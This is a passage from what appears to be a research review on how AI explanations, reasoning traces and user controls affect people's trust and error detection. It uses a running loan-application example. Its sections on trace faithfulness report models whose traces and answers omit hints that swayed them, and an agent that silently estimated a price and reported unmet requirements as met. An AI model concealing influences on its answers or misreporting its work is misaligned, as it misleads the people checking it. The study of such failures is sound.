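| Answer only | "No, she can't afford it." |
| Summary | "Her total repayments would exceed the bank's limit." |
| Full trace | Everything the model wrote, including a false start with her yearly income |
| Single steps | 700 + 320 = 1,020, then 40% of 2,400 = 960, then 1,020 is more than 960 |
| Single words | The same text, with "320" shaded because the model was unsure of it |
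| Action log | The agent opened Ana's file, looked up the interest rate and ran a calculator |

The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes progressive disclosure here too, and argues that it could support trust better than a coarse or a detailed explanation alone. Experiments conflict on whether more detail helps people reject wrong answers.

### What current products offer

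Commercial systems mostly show a summary, if they show any reasoning at all. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation for developers building on Claude models, lists three display settings, none of which returns the full reasoning. "Summarized" returns a summary written by a different model, "omitted" returns nothing, and "updates" returns only the short progress notes that some models write between actions. "Omitted" is the default on the newest models, so people using an app built on them see no reasoning unless its developer asks for it. The system may refuse a request to put the reasoning in the answer instead.

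Developers used to have more choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing service, AWS.

OpenAI doesn't return raw reasoning to developers either. It has offered summaries of several lengths, but not for every model. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post on the company's developer forum, JD42 complained that the short summaries had stopped arriving. According to documentation quoted in a reply, the "auto" setting selects the most detailed summary the model supports.

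Both companies also have an "effort" setting, which is easy to confuse with the display setting because a button labelled "more thinking" could control either. Effort changes how much the model reasons, so it can change the answer, while the display setting changes only what the user sees.

Developers control all of these settings and decide whether to pass them on to users. Some users would probably want them. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often.

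### A trace may not report what produced the answer

Showing the full trace would not guarantee that it is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

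Young then tested models whose parameters anyone can download. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the trace. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. A user who sees a summary of the trace will learn about it only if the summarising model kept the acknowledgment.

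An unfaithful trace can still help someone check an answer. The sum 700 + 320 = 1,020 is right however the model arrived at it. But if the officer wants to know whether Ana's address influenced the model, she needs a faithful trace, and she can't find out whether she has one by checking the arithmetic. The user studies below mostly test whether people can judge the answer or find a mistake in the reasoning, and neither task requires a faithful trace.

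### Reasoning that leaves out a fact the user knows

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested what happens when a user knows something important that the AI doesn't. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined the right hiring decision.

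Participants first learned from ten past hiring decisions. They then judged each candidate on their own, saw a language model's recommendation, and judged the candidate again, earning $0.075 for every correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI knew the personality rating. For the next 20, only the participants saw it, and the researchers told them this.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three displays. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group read one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third group read three such lines. The text appeared word by word, as it does in commercial chatbots.

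| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained in the second half, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups used the extra fact and made better decisions with it. But participants who read the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often, although they knew it lacked the most important rating, and their accuracy improved less. Agreement was almost the same for brief and extensive reasoning, so a button that shortened the text would probably have changed little. The brief version still included an argument for a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a one-line summary.

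The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret than the rise in agreement. Each group's gain is the change in its accuracy from the first half to the second, and Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly raised accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. The group shown reasoning may therefore have gained less partly because it started out more accurate. Their design would also let them calculate the two reliance ratios, but they mainly report overall agreement and accuracy, which combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

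### Arguments for an answer, and arguments against it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, separated right answers from wrong ones. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow the science but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment.

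The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays: the answer alone, the full trace from DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and an explanation with arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote both explanations after seeing the answer, so they do not describe how R1 reached the answer, although they could still help people judge it.

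The paper reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that people accepted). These are enough to work out how often people accepted wrong answers. Imagine 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. People who saw the answer alone had a recall of 60.9%, so they accepted 60.9 of the correct ones. Their precision was 53.3%, so they accepted 60.9 ÷ 0.533, or about 114 answers in all, and about 53 of those were wrong. In general, when half the answers are wrong,

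wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

The paper also gives acceptance rates directly, and they differ from the derived ones by about a percentage point at most.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, derived | Wrong answers accepted, as published | Gap between the published rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 53% | 54.2% | 6 points |
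| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 52% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 55% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's reasoning trace accepted many more correct answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about as many wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for people who saw arguments for and against the answer. The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are both "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The figures don't support this for traces. It fits one-sided explanations better, because these did raise acceptance of wrong answers, although they raised acceptance of correct answers by more.

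The paper also states that people accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones only when shown arguments for and against. According to its own figures, they did both with the summary too, though to a lesser extent.

The two-sided format stands out because its readers were cautious. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, while trace readers accepted 64.5%. People who saw the answer alone also accepted 57.3%, but readers of both sides chose better which ones to accept. A cautious format suits tasks where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, but it is a disadvantage when the AI is usually right. If the AI were right nine times in ten and these acceptance rates stayed the same, trace readers would judge 72% of answers correctly and readers of both sides 66%, both below the 90% that somebody would get by accepting everything.

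None of these results is firm. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so two groups would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The difference would have to be even larger because each person made several judgments. No difference in how often people accepted wrong answers is that large, and the rise in acceptance of correct answers, from 60.4% to 75.0%, is borderline.

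Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, although only the traces came from the model that gave the answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they were more likely to accept the answer (86.7% of the time, versus 35.6% when they found it unhelpful) but less likely to judge it correctly (55.8% versus 66.7%).

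### Marking the uncertain steps or words

A system can also keep the whole response and mark the uncertain parts. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's responses, half of which were wrong. Everyone read the same text, and the researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays.

One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole response. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw uncertain words shaded red and could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before the system highlighted it, which gave them a little control over detail.

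| Uncertainty shown for | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading words raised overall agreement significantly, from 67.4% to 73.0%, but agreement rose for correct and wrong responses alike, and the gap between the two stayed at 31 points. Similarly, the confident explanation at the bank made officers defer more without judging better. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the displays. Because the threshold came with the shading, the comparison can't isolate the threshold's effect.

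Participants could open links or search the web before answering, and they did both less often when shown the step-by-step diagram. Link clicks fell from 56% of questions to 32%, and searches from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. But participants were no more accurate with the diagram, and they were less confident in their own answers. Their accuracy didn't measurably fall either, possibly because the questions were so hard that searching helped little.

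The displays differed in how they measured uncertainty as well as in their level of detail. The single score and the diagram used the model's own numerical estimates of its uncertainty. The shading used the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote, which is not the probability that a claim is true. A model can split its probability between "severe" and "serious" and then assign a high probability to a false dose. A reader may take the unshaded text around the dose as a reason to accept the answer.

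### Reviewing an agent's work

An agent's log can contain dozens of steps, many of them trivial. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI also lets users edit its plans and approve its actions, but the studies focused on finding errors.

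In the first study, participants used the standard display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. Participants also found the log long, repetitive and hard to come back to.

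The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's actions, a written account linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's result was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the specification. Participants also took longest with the specification, averaging almost nine minutes, compared with six and a half for each of the other displays. Each display was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty.

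People who accepted a wrong result often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A sensible plan can still be carried out wrongly, and a flowchart makes the plan much easier to see than the mistake.

In the third study, the researchers put the requirements and assumptions beside the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Every participant judged four results with this display and four with the standard one, in a balanced order.

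| | Standard display | Linked display |
|---|---|---|
| Results judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong result correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is 37 correct judgments out of 48 instead of 35. The increase in confidence is more worrying, although the estimate is so imprecise that the true increase could be close to zero. The green ticks beside the requirements are a likely cause, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. The display made the evidence easier to find, but it also presented the agent's assessment of its own work as if somebody had checked it.

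### Finding the wrong step in a maths solution

The clearest success comes from school mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to judge whether solutions to word problems were correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the reasoning as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats.

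| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of connected steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both measures, but did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy. People worked slightly faster with them, though that difference may be due to chance. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, identification of the wrong step and time, presumably because of a copying error, but it reports separate statistics for the comparisons between individual formats.

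The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each person judged were wrong. Somebody who called every solution wrong would score 90%, more than any group achieved, so a format could raise this score just by making people more suspicious. The second column is better evidence because the solutions had four to seven steps, and guessing would identify the wrong step at most a quarter of the time.

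The experiment also can't show which feature helped. The interactive versions placed the problem beside the solution, summarised the given facts, coloured each quantity consistently and had buttons for moving through the reasoning. The buttons let participants control the pace, but the format determined the level of detail. Colouring doesn't always help. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites earlier research in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones persuasive.

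Zhou and colleagues gave each person only one correct solution, so they could learn little about false alarms, where someone sees an error in a correct solution. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured false alarms as well. They showed fifty people reasoning in six formats, in random order, and inserted an error into some of it.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Inserted error located | False alarms |
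|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, followed by its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Plain steps did best in Lim and colleagues' study, whereas ordinary text did worst in Zhou and colleagues' study. The two results may be compatible, because Zhou and colleagues kept the same reasoning and made each step easier to see, while Lim and colleagues had a model write new reasoning for every format, with plans or subproblems added. Extra structure gives readers more to inspect but also to misread. The percentages are rough because each person checked only one example of each format for errors.

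### What separates the successes from the failures

One difference between these tasks is whether the person could see the evidence needed to catch the mistake. In a word problem, the given numbers and the faulty calculation are both on the screen. But the AI's reasoning left out the most important fact in the hiring experiment and the real youth price in the aquarium task. A more detailed account of the model's reasoning doesn't reveal facts it never considered. Suppose Ana will finish paying off a car loan next month, which will cut her repayments by €350, and the model hasn't taken this into account. Its advice is wrong even though every step in its calculation is correct.

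Missing information is also harder to notice than false information. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a model's reasoning about one moral situation. Readers reported an error in 69% of the traces that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound traces. A confident tone reduced detection without changing how much people said they trusted the system. Summaries leave things out by design, so they may hide the kind of fault that people find hardest to spot.

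The reader's ability matters too. Undergraduates can do school arithmetic, but most of the high-school graduates in the study by Palod and colleagues could not solve the exam problems. Participants who said they already knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly from the model's answer alone and 64% with the trace. For those who said they could not solve the problem, the figures were 47% and 59%. These subgroups are small and self-selected, but the pattern suggests that a trace may distract experts and help beginners somewhat.

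Participants also had different instructions. Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues asked people to locate a faulty step, which forced them to read the steps, whereas Chen and colleagues asked only whom to hire. Ordinary chatbot use is much closer to the hiring task, so the gains in error detection may shrink outside the laboratory. No experiment has varied the instruction, the reader's knowledge and the visible evidence separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

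It is also unknown what happens when people choose the level of detail themselves, because the researchers set it in all of these studies. Participants could at most adjust the pace, move a threshold or open details within the display they were given.

Users' preferences suggest that letting them choose freely would have mixed results. In the study by Lim and colleagues, people liked the plan followed by its execution best, but they missed over 40% of the inserted errors in that format. Palod and colleagues found that people rated one-sided explanations the most helpful but accepted the most wrong answers when given them. The agent users, however, liked the specification best and also caught the most errors with it. When the same people ranked the displays for checking results, they put the full log first, although the study had not measured how accurately they judged results with the log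 alone.

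## Constraining what an explanation may contain

Users can also restrict what an explanation contains. Ana could fix a feature, so that the bank's software never suggests undoing her missed payments. She could set a permitted range, such as a loan of at least €9,000, or use weights to favour some changes over others. In an attribution, she could choose which features appear. Users of an image classifier can sometimes choose which regions of a picture the model may use. None of these controls retrains the model, though choosing different image regions can change its output.

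### How a counterfactual search compares changes

To find the closest counterfactual, the search needs a measure of distance. Kölmel and colleagues used this one:

distance = Σ w · |change| / range

The sum runs over all the features. For each one, |change| is how far its value moves in either direction, the range is the difference between its lowest and highest values, and w is a weight, normally 1. Dividing by the range makes it possible to add changes in euros to changes in years.

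Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by earning €10,000 more a year or by paying off €10,000 of debt. The software scores each change by dividing it by the range in the bank's data, and proposes the one with the lower score. Incomes span €100,000 and debts span €50,000, so the raise scores 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, the debt reduction scores 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2, and the software proposes the raise. The applicant knows she won't get one, so she triples the weight on income. The raise now scores 0.3, and the software proposes paying off debt. A weight only discourages a change, so the software could still propose the raise if paying off debt were not enough to get her the loan.

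The range depends on the bank's data and may have little to do with how hard a change is. If one very rich applicant stretched the income range to €400,000, the same raise would count as a change of 0.025. Even with triple weight, it would count as a smaller change than paying off debt, so the applicant who set the weight would see no effect.

It is also easy to interpret a weight as the opposite of what it means. Someone who marks income as "important" may mean that it should stay as it is, or that it is the thing to change. The paper by Kölmel and colleagues describes its slider both ways, but in its formula a higher weight always increases the penalty for a change.

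Trying every possible input would take too long, so their software, an adapted version of a program called DiCE, uses a search modelled on evolution:

1. It creates a set of altered copies of the input.
2. It changes some values at random, within the valid ranges, and swaps values between copies.
3. It scores each copy by its distance, plus a penalty of 100 if the model's output hasn't changed.
4. It keeps the copies with the lowest scores and repeats the process until it has enough counterfactuals, the scores stop improving, or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

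With five features and normal weights, the distance can't exceed 5, so the penalty of 100 ensures that a copy that changes the output ranks above one that doesn't.

### When the constraints leave no solution

The same formula gives a cost for each change that would get Ana the 12 points she needs. The ranges are invented.

| Change | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 2 ÷ 10 | 0.20 |
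| Loan of €3,000 | 12,000 ÷ 40,000 | 0.30 |
| Monthly repayments of €100 | 600 ÷ 2,000 | 0.30 |
| Loan of €9,000 and repayments of €400 | 6,000 ÷ 40,000 + 300 ÷ 2,000 | 0.30 |
| Monthly income of €3,600 | 1,200 ÷ 3,000 | 0.40 |
| Twelve more years in the job | 12 ÷ 30 | 0.40 |

Without constraints, the software tells Ana that she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. If she holds that feature fixed, three changes tie at 0.30, and the software can return any of them. If she also needs at least €9,000, the software can no longer suggest the €3,000 loan.

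Suppose Ana rules out changes to her income and her time in the job as well, needs to borrow at least €12,000, and can't get her repayments below €400. The smaller loan adds 3 points and the lower repayments add 6. That brings her to 47, three points short, so no counterfactual meets her conditions.

In the software used by Kölmel and colleagues, the user then gets an error message about overly restrictive settings. The message appears whenever the search stops before finding enough counterfactuals, but a random search can miss some that exist. Ana might also read it as "nothing will get you a loan", when the problem is only that nothing within her limits will. A more useful message would show how close she can get within her limits and which further changes would get her the loan: "You would reach 47 points. You would get the loan if you borrowed €9,000, cut your repayments to €250 or earned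 €300 more a month."

### Usable advice and hidden reasons

Holding missed payments constant gives Ana advice she can follow, but it also removes from the explanation the feature that lowered her score the most. If she reads only "borrow €9,000 and cut your repayments to €400", she may conclude that the bank refused her for asking for too much, although the amount she requested counted in her favour. She also has no reason to check whether the bank recorded her missed payments correctly.

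A constraint that suits one question can prevent an explanation from answering another. An adviser would sensibly fix an applicant's age, because nobody can become younger. But an auditor checking whether the bank's model penalises older applicants would need to let age vary, because no counterfactual with a fixed age could reveal the penalty. The risk of missing such a penalty is greater when the bank sets the constraint, because the applicant may not know that the constraint exists and the bank may prefer her not to find out.

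Leaving a feature out of an attribution causes a similar problem. If the explanation omits missed payments, the other shares in Ana's score add up to −11, although her score is 20 points below the average applicant's. A line reading "other features: −9" would at least show that something is missing. For counterfactuals, the software could apply constraints only to its advice and list the fixed features beside it, with the points each one took off her score.

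### Predicting which words a user finds relevant

When people explain something, they leave out most of the causes and pick those they think the listener needs. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that imitates this. It highlights the ten words that, according to LIME, most influenced a model's judgment of a film review as positive or negative, then greys out those the user would probably consider irrelevant.

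To find out what a user considers relevant, the system first collects opinions on ten sample reviews. In the open version, users write down the words that matter for judging each review. In the critique version, they agree or disagree with each word the system has highlighted. *Selective Explanations* describes how these answers train a small statistical model to predict whether the user would find a word in a new review relevant. The system greys out words predicted to be irrelevant but keeps them visible, so a user can still see that the film model relied on a word like "this". Hiding these words would make the display cleaner but less faithful to the model.

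In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw the original highlights. The other two gave their opinions first, either from scratch (the open version) or by reacting to an existing explanation (the critique version). Accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly between the groups, though the open group tended to do worst on both. The open group had named only 11 different words on average, while the critique group had marked about 52 as relevant. The open group's ten most common words were all positive, and the system often greyed out useful words such as "best" and "like". The critique version produced better constraints than the open version.

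For the second experiment, Lai and colleagues pooled the opinions of everyone in the critique group and used the majority view to select highlights. They recruited 161 new people, who gave no opinions, and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw the same 20 reviews as before, one with the original highlights and one with the selected ones. The other two saw reviews drawn at random, again one with the original highlights and one with the selected ones. The table gives the results for the random reviews. The second row is calculated from the published rates of overall agreement, 69.0% and 63.3%, using the fact that the AI was again wrong half the time.

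| | Original highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct advice accepted, derived | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Correct final judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |

Here people became better at telling good advice from bad. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice grew from 49 points to 64, and they didn't reject more correct advice. On the original 20 reviews, however, the selected highlights made no significant difference, and accuracy was if anything slightly lower. Lai and colleagues point out that mistakes in the first experiment were concentrated in two of those reviews, which may be the reason. But with about 40 people in each group, the result needs repeating on other reviews.

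The improvement may have come from removing words that misled the model. Among the reviews that the AI misjudged, the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. Most people know which words express an opinion about a film, so filtering by their judgment tends to remove the misleading ones. The same filtering might not work for loans. If a loan officer wrongly believed that only missed payments matter, the software would grey out any information that could show him he was wrong.

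The people whose decisions improved had no control over the highlights. Giving their own opinions led people in the first experiment to rate the AI as more useful but the work as more mentally demanding. In the second experiment, where the opinions came from others, neither rating changed significantly. It seems that control improved people's opinion of the system and better selection of highlights improved decisions.

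### Choosing the image regions a model may use

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) let users control a bird classifier's attention. The classifier divides a photograph into a grid of 49 squares and compares them with squares from similar training photographs. Users could select which squares it should use, and it then produced a new prediction and explanation. In one example, the classifier used only squares showing a bird's body and predicted summer tanager. When the user added the beak, it correctly predicted cardinal.

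Eighteen people, mostly machine-learning students, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original prediction. About half the predictions were wrong.

| | Fixed explanation | Choice of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 39.9% | 40.6% |
| Correct decisions | 72.7% | 73.6% |

The difference in correct decisions was not statistically significant, and people were no better at catching errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most of the birds were already centred and clearly visible, so users had little to correct.

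Participants also seem to have treated a stable prediction as a correct one. They accepted 91% of the correct predictions that stayed the same when they changed the regions, and 75% of those that didn't. They accepted 47% of the wrong predictions that stayed the same, and 35% to 38% of those that didn't. Testing a prediction this way helps only if correct predictions stay the same much more often than wrong ones, and users can't know whether they do.

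### Fixed, random and user-set parameters

In the experiments with films and birds, people who had control also saw different explanations from people who did not. Kölmel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of control from the effect of seeing different explanations by giving every group access to the same information (informational parity). Their 64 participants were students of technical subjects, and most knew little or nothing about explainable AI.

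Each participant spent 30 minutes investigating a model with five inputs, labelled only A to E so that nobody could guess their effects from general knowledge. A, B and C affected the output, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. Participants could open ten cases and, for any of them, request a set of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked.

In the fixed group, every weight stayed at its normal value and no feature was excluded. In the random group, the software chose new weights for every request and excluded each feature with 15% probability. Participants in the user-set group chose the weights and exclusions themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about which features mattered, what the model would predict for new cases, and which change would reverse a prediction.

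| | Fixed | Random | User-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Cases opened plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
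| Seconds spent on each case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

Neither objective understanding nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups, although Kölmel and colleagues had expected the random group to score highest on both. People who set the parameters themselves explored about twice as much as the fixed group and reported the highest mental demand and frustration.

The experiment had only 21 or 22 people in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests user control could have raised scores by up to about half a point out of 10, or lowered them by more than one point. All three groups also scored fairly well, which suggests the model was simple enough to understand without any settings.

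The fixed group rated its own understanding of the algorithm higher than the user-set group rated theirs. Kölmel and colleagues connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth. But the fixed group's answers were just as good, so its higher ratings may not have been an illusion. The rating question was about "the application's algorithm", and people with sliders had more to understand in the application.

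Participants who could exclude features did so for a third of the possible settings, more than twice as often as the software did in the random group. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to simplify the task. Participants may also have been experimenting sensibly, since holding some features fixed makes it easier to see what the others do.

The groups were not fully matched either, because the fixed group could request unlimited counterfactuals but never one for which the software had been told to leave a particular feature unchanged. The random and user-set groups make a fairer comparison, and there too control did not improve understanding. The experiment can't show whether control affects reliance, because participants never had to accept or reject the model's advice.

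### Constraints on the controls themselves

If setting parameters is tiring, designers can offer fewer of them. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier with three kinds of control. A slider filtered out the less important parts of the explanation. Another control displayed labels when the user pointed at the picture. The third let users edit six parts of the bird, for example by changing the colour of its wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

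Twelve participants said the filter made explanations less overwhelming, and twelve found the edits overwhelming. Participants could edit six parts of the bird, with two options for each, which made 64 birds possible. They struggled to tell which edit had caused which change. In 61 of 72 trials, they made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore suggest that software should prevent several edits at once, limit the number of options, and start with a static explanation that is good enough on its own. Twenty participants still found the edits useful for understanding the model's general reasoning.

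The study recorded opinions and behaviour, but did not test whether people could spot the classifier's mistakes. Its static and interactive versions also differed in content, because the filtered heatmaps lacked the colour gradient of the static ones. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users might keep editing until an explanation matches what they already believe. Ana could do the same by adding constraints until the only reason left in the explanation is the size of her loan.

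Designers can also set all the constraints themselves and return a range of solutions. "Repay between €350 and €400 a month" leaves Ana more freedom than a single figure. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested such interval counterfactuals with 236 people who estimated house prices. Other participants saw single-point counterfactuals, feature attributions or no explanation. The researchers fixed each house's postcode, energy efficiency and monument status, and required at least one bathroom and 30 square metres of living space. These limits keep the counterfactuals realistic, but prevented them from showing participants how much the location mattered.

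When people could see the AI's prediction, those who were also shown intervals estimated prices more accurately than those given no explanation. Single points and attributions did not produce a significant improvement. The types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although the paper calls intervals clearly superior to the others. Intervals didn't help people predict the AI's output for new houses.

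When participants could choose between the AI's estimate and their own, those who had seen intervals chose the AI's more often, as long as they could see all the features of the house. This was often a good choice because the AI was usually more accurate than they were. But the study did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether people relied on the AI more in the right cases.

### What each group could find out

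The best evidence that interactive explanations improve understanding comes from *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a student-admissions study that Kölmel and colleagues cite. In it, 199 people were asked to work out how an algorithm judged applicants described by 15 attributes. Some could browse a fixed set of applicants, while others could change any attribute and watch the decision change. Half of each group also saw how the attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The table gives the average number of correct answers to 12 questions about the algorithm.

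| | Fixed applicants | Adjustable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Decision and how it adds up | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The control group averaged 4.6 correct answers. Being able to adjust the applicants therefore led to 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers and did not change trust, but people took a little over four minutes longer. The paper reports a gain of two answers, apparently because its static group includes people who saw no explanation.

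People who could adjust an applicant's attributes had access to far more information. They could raise one test score, keep everything else the same, and see the result. Several of the questions were about this kind of change. Two applicants from a fixed set usually differ in many attributes at once, which makes it hard to tell which attribute mattered. Showing fixed pairs of applicants who differed in only one attribute might have closed much of the gap.

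More information doesn't always help, however. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared static and interactive explanations on three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and guessing a person's profession from a short biography. The static version showed the AI's prediction and coloured the features according to their influence. The interactive version added the exact weights and let people change the features to see what the AI would predict.

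The interactive group could get more information about the model but did not make more accurate predictions. On the two tasks about defendants, they found the AI's help more useful. They were also more likely to name age and race as important, less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model, and more often wrong when they disagreed with it. Half of the test cases came from groups missing from the training data, such as younger defendants. The AI was about ten points less accurate on these groups. The researchers had hoped people would catch more of its mistakes there, but interactive explanations did not reliably improve performance.

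| Study | What control added to the information | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The decision for any applicant | Knowledge of the model | Better |
| Kölmel and colleagues | Little, by design | Knowledge of the model | No difference |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact weights and the prediction for any altered case | Predictions about people | No gain |
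| Nguyen and colleagues | About two more predictions for each photograph | Spotting wrong predictions | No significant gain |

The two studies that tested people's knowledge of the model disagreed mostly because they differed in how much extra information control gave people. People with control learned more when it let them see things the static group couldn't, but not when both groups could see nearly the same things. Participants in the experiments with defendants and birds had a harder task, because rejecting a wrong prediction requires knowing both how the model works and where it departs from reality. If Ana's loan officer learns that the model subtracts 6 points for a missed payment, he still doesn't know whether 6 is too many.

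These studies also differed in their tasks, participants and models, so a direct test would be better. An experimenter could record every what-if case that one group tries and show the recordings to a second group that cannot choose its own. Both groups would see the same cases in the same order, so any difference between the groups would come from choosing the cases.

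## Explanations shown only on request, and the cost of checking

Users can sometimes also control whether and when an explanation appears. Suppose a loan officer reviews Ana's file with help from the bank's model. The screen could always show the model's recommendation with its explanation, or it could show the explanation only when he clicks a button. It could also withhold both until he has entered his own decision or waited 30 seconds.

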